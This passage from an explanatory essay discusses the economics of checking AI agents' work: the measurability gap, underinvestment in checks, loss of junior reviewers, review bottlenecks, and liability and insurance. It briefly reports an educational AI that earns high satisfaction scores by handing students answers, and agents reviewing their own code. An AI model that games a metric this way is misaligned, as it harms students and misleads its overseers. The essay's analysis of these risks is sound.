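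Suppose an economy has 100 tasks. Agents can do 50 of them cheaply, people can afford to check 60, and 40 are in both groups. If computing power then doubles, the number of tasks agents can do cheaply also doubles in the simplest version of the model.

| Zone | Cheap to automate | Affordable to check | Tasks before | Tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 40 | 60 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 10 | 40 |
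| Human artisan | No | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 30 | 0 |

The number of tasks that agents can do and people can check rises by half, while the number that agents can do but nobody can afford to check quadruples. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks agents can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check. In this example, it rises from −10 to 40 percentage points. A negative gap doesn't rule out risk, since ten tasks were already in the runaway risk zone when the gap was −10.

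The model probably exaggerates the problem in two ways. It multiplies the checker's wage by the whole time until the outcome is known, although an investor waiting five years can do other work in the meantime. Catalini and colleagues reply that the checker is responsible for the outcome throughout, but carrying a risk for five years rarely costs five years' wages. The model also counts unverified work as adding nothing to production, even when it is correct. If 95 of 100 unread changes work, the company has 95 useful changes.

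### Why a company might skip the check

Suppose 2% of an agent's changes contain a serious fault that costs $50,000, for an expected loss of $1,000 per change. A $300 check that finds 80% of these faults prevents an average loss of $800 per change, so it is well worth doing.

But if the company bears only 10% of the loss and its customers bear the rest, the check saves the company $80. By skipping it, the company gains $220 per change and costs its customers $720. Competition makes this worse when buyers can't tell whether work has been checked, because a company that checks has to charge more for work that looks the same.

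The harm can stay hidden for a long time. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an educational AI that gets high satisfaction scores by giving students the answers. The school may not find out for years how little the students have learned.

### Training the next reviewers

People usually learn to judge work by doing it. If agents take over the routine tasks that junior employees used to do, there may be fewer experienced reviewers later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simple version of their model, people gain experience from routine work and from practice, and a fixed share of it is lost each year. In the long run:

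experience = (routine work + practice) ÷ share lost each year

If agents halve the amount of routine work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by half and checking costs twice as much. This happens slowly. If 5% of experience is lost each year, checking costs about 12% more after five years and 25% more after ten. A company could therefore cut junior jobs today and not notice a shortage of reviewers until fixing it would take years.

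Practice can make up for lost routine work, but in the model each lost hour takes an hour of practice to replace. A company that used to get 20 hours of useful work a week from a junior engineer would have to pay for 20 hours of exercises, and a competitor could then hire the engineer away.

There is some evidence that junior jobs are disappearing. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaces people's work. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows in theory how a company that reorganizes its jobs can keep the more expert job and eliminate the less expert one.

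In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents, and ruled out a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. But a firm can keep its headcount steady while hiring fewer beginners. And even a clear fall in junior hiring wouldn't show that future reviewers will be worse. The model also assumes that people learn nothing from reviewing. If juniors do learn from it, as Houck believes, the loss of experience would be smaller, provided they get to review.

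### What the model assumes and what it proves

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents will be able to do nearly every task cheaply | Assumed, since the cost of each task falls toward zero as computing power grows |
| People's ability to check will lag behind | Derived, if more computing power doesn't make human checking cheaper |
| Less routine work will make checking more expensive | Derived, if people learn only from routine work and practice, and wages stay fixed |
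| Companies will check too little when others bear part of the loss | Derived from a standard model of public goods |
| Using AI to check AI will let agents drift further from what people want | Assumed, through a penalty for shared errors |
| Young workers are losing jobs in exposed occupations | Data from other researchers |

Catalini and colleagues do not estimate the cost of verifying any real task, so the model can't be used to predict when, or how tightly, checking will limit growth. The claim about the loss of routine work also depends on how wages behave. In an extension of the model where experts' pay rises faster than their experience, more experience makes checking more expensive.

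### Software output in 2031

The November revision of Chen and Stratton's paper simulates the next five years of software production, according to Woodruff. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year.

The 57.8% limit is much lower than Amdahl's law would suggest. For output to level off there, 63% of the original work would have to be impossible to speed up, but review takes only 10–15% of developers' hours. One reason may be that, in Chen and Stratton's model, AI lowers the quality of the code that reaches reviewers, so each unit of finished software needs more review. Another may be that coders can't switch to reviewing as freely in the model as they can under Amdahl's law.

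Neither scenario is a forecast. Review will probably get faster over five years as companies spend heavily on speeding it up, but it may not improve as quickly as coding. Woodruff worries that companies tempted by the larger number will make review look faster, for example by approving more changes automatically or setting targets for merge times. The flat use of new apps in Demirer and colleagues' data also suggests that more software is not always more valuable.

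### Bottlenecks in the wider economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study the same problem across the whole US economy. They call tasks that hold back production "weak links". If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, and the output of all other tasks stays the same, then total output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

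Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. Software is about 2% of the economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise total output by less than 1%. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise output by about 19% (the paper gives 18%). These numbers depend heavily on *σ*. If *σ* were 0.75, making the same third infinitely productive would more than triple output.

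When *σ* is 0.5, the formula gives the same upper limit as Amdahl's law. If writing is 80% of the cost of software and review is 20%, infinitely fast writing makes output five times as large. But Demirer and colleagues estimated *σ* at 0.25 for software, and at that value infinitely fast writing raises output by 71%. This is fairly close to Chen and Stratton's 57.8%, though the two models differ and the match could be a coincidence.

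In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the long run, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has in American business generally. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5% of tasks could never be automated, infinite productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

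Checking could be one of those tasks, but Jones and Tonetti don't model it separately. Their estimates of past automation are also shaky, because they come from asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in which year. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 for private business as a whole.

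Many people who follow AI closely expect these bottlenecks to disappear sooner. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about how long people will be needed, which for verification means how quickly the human part of the work can shrink.

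### If checking gets cheaper

AI can speed up review as well as writing. Eastwood reports that researchers expect improved AI to address the bottlenecks in software. In the 100-hour example, an AI reviewer that saved a third of the human review time would raise the overall speedup from 3.6 to 4.7 and its upper limit from 5 to 7.5. If review also became ten times faster, the whole job would be ten times faster and review would no longer be a bottleneck.

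This has already happened for mathematical proofs written in Lean. Progress has been slower where nobody has written down what counts as correct, and people still do most of the reviewing there, even at firms with AI review tools.

Companies may also cut the cost of checking by checking badly. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written. This is cheap, but it lifts the limit that human checking places on the gains from AI only if it finds about as many faults as the human review it replaces.

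### If agents make fewer mistakes

Better agents should need less checking. By Lijo's rule, work isn't worth checking at all once faults are rare enough, and checking would then stop limiting output.

But companies also give better agents more important work. Suppose an agent's fault rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the company moves it from internal reports, where a fault costs $1,000, to customer contracts, where a fault costs $20,000. The expected loss per document rises from $100 to $200, so checking is worth more. If the agent had stayed on internal reports, the expected loss would have fallen to $10, and the company could probably have stopped checking the reports.

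As agents improve, human checking therefore stops limiting the gains from one kind of work after another, and people move on to checking work that agents have only recently started doing. How much checking remains depends on how fast companies give agents riskier work. Companies also have to check some work to collect evidence that an agent has become reliable enough.

### If users find the faults

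A company can also release the work and judge it by its results. For example, an online shop can show a new checkout page to 1% of its customers for a day and withdraw it if orders fall. This tests whether customers can still buy things without anyone having to read every line of the code.

Judging agents' work by its results works best when faults show up quickly and the company can undo them. The property company Zillow used an algorithm to price homes and discovered in 2021 that it had been paying too much, but by then it owned the homes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that some of an agent's actions may be impossible to reverse. A security flaw may also have no effect on sales until someone exploits it.

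Judging by results doesn't remove all the human work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that less supervision moves verification to other stages. People have to decide beforehand what the agent may do, then validate the result and repair any damage afterward. This may take an hour instead of a day for the checkout page, but for an agent that negotiates with suppliers, deciding what it may agree to could take longer than reading its emails.

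### If firms reorganize

Companies can move people from producing work to checking it. Gans and Goldfarb model this shift in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, the quality of the final product is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so one bad task can ruin the whole product. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others.

Suppose an analyst splits the day equally between writing a report and checking it, and the quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it. The report's quality is the product of the two, 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If an agent writes the report as well as the analyst did, the analyst can check it all day, and the report's quality rises to 50%. Even an agent that writes at a quality of 30% would raise the report's quality slightly, from 25% to 30%, because the checking is better.

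This assumes the analyst still has one report to check. If the agent writes two a day, each report gets half a day of checking and its quality falls back to 25%. Reorganizing therefore helps most when a company doesn't use all the saved time to produce more.

The model also suggests that the remaining human tasks become more valuable, which can raise workers' pay. Higher pay should attract more people to reviewing, but they need years to gain experience. If companies have cut the junior jobs that provided this experience, the supply of reviewers will grow even more slowly.

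A company can also reduce the review load by starting fewer projects. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas because engineers' time was expensive. He says review is "the only gate left" now that anyone can turn an idea into code. If companies went back to filtering ideas first, agents would produce less, but companies would mostly drop the ideas they valued least. This approach seems inexpensive, and it doesn't depend on better AI.

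### Liability and insurance

Making companies pay for the harm their agents cause would give them a reason to check the agents' work. In the example, the company skips the $300 check because it bears only 10% of the loss. If it had to bear at least 37.5%, the check would pay for itself. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, liability raises the verification budget, so more tasks become affordable to verify.

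Insurance can put a price on this risk. Suppose an insurer charges 20% more than the expected loss and the company is liable for all the damage.

| Type of change | Premium without a check | Premium with a check | Check plus premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault costs $50,000 | $1,200 | $240 | $540 |
| Fault costs $1,000 | $24 | $4.80 | $304.80 |

The company would check the expensive kind of change and insure the cheap kind without checking it. This would be better than requiring people to check everything, because customers would get compensation for the remaining faults and the company would save its reviewers' time for the changes where it matters.

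Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to start selling insured results, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". A seller that promises to pay for failures has a reason to check its agents' work, and the promise helps buyers distinguish careful sellers from careless ones. They also expect the best experts to gather in a few large firms that can afford to cover the losses, which could leave smaller companies with little access to good checking. These predictions are theoretical and aren't based on data about actual premiums.

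To set premiums, insurers need to know how often agents fail and how well each company checks their work. Catalini and colleagues want governments to require standard incident reports and records of what agents did. Many companies aren't ready to provide this information. In the LeadDev survey, only 14% of respondents said their organizations consistently applied clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code. If insurers couldn't tell which companies review work well, they would have to charge them all the same, and companies would again have little reason to check.

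Liability also works poorly if a company can't pay. A start-up with $1 million can lose at most $1 million, even if its agent causes $100 million in damage. Compulsory insurance would help, because the start-up would have to pay for the whole risk in advance.

Faults that affect many companies at once are harder to insure. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year, and their losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year. If all 1,000 use the same model and the same fault hits them together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. It would need far more capital to cover that year, so premiums would rise. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to a single weak link, such as the financial system, can be very costly for everyone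 who depends on it. Insurance is therefore better suited to scattered faults than to disasters of that kind. Governments may have to require checks against such disasters, whatever the premium.
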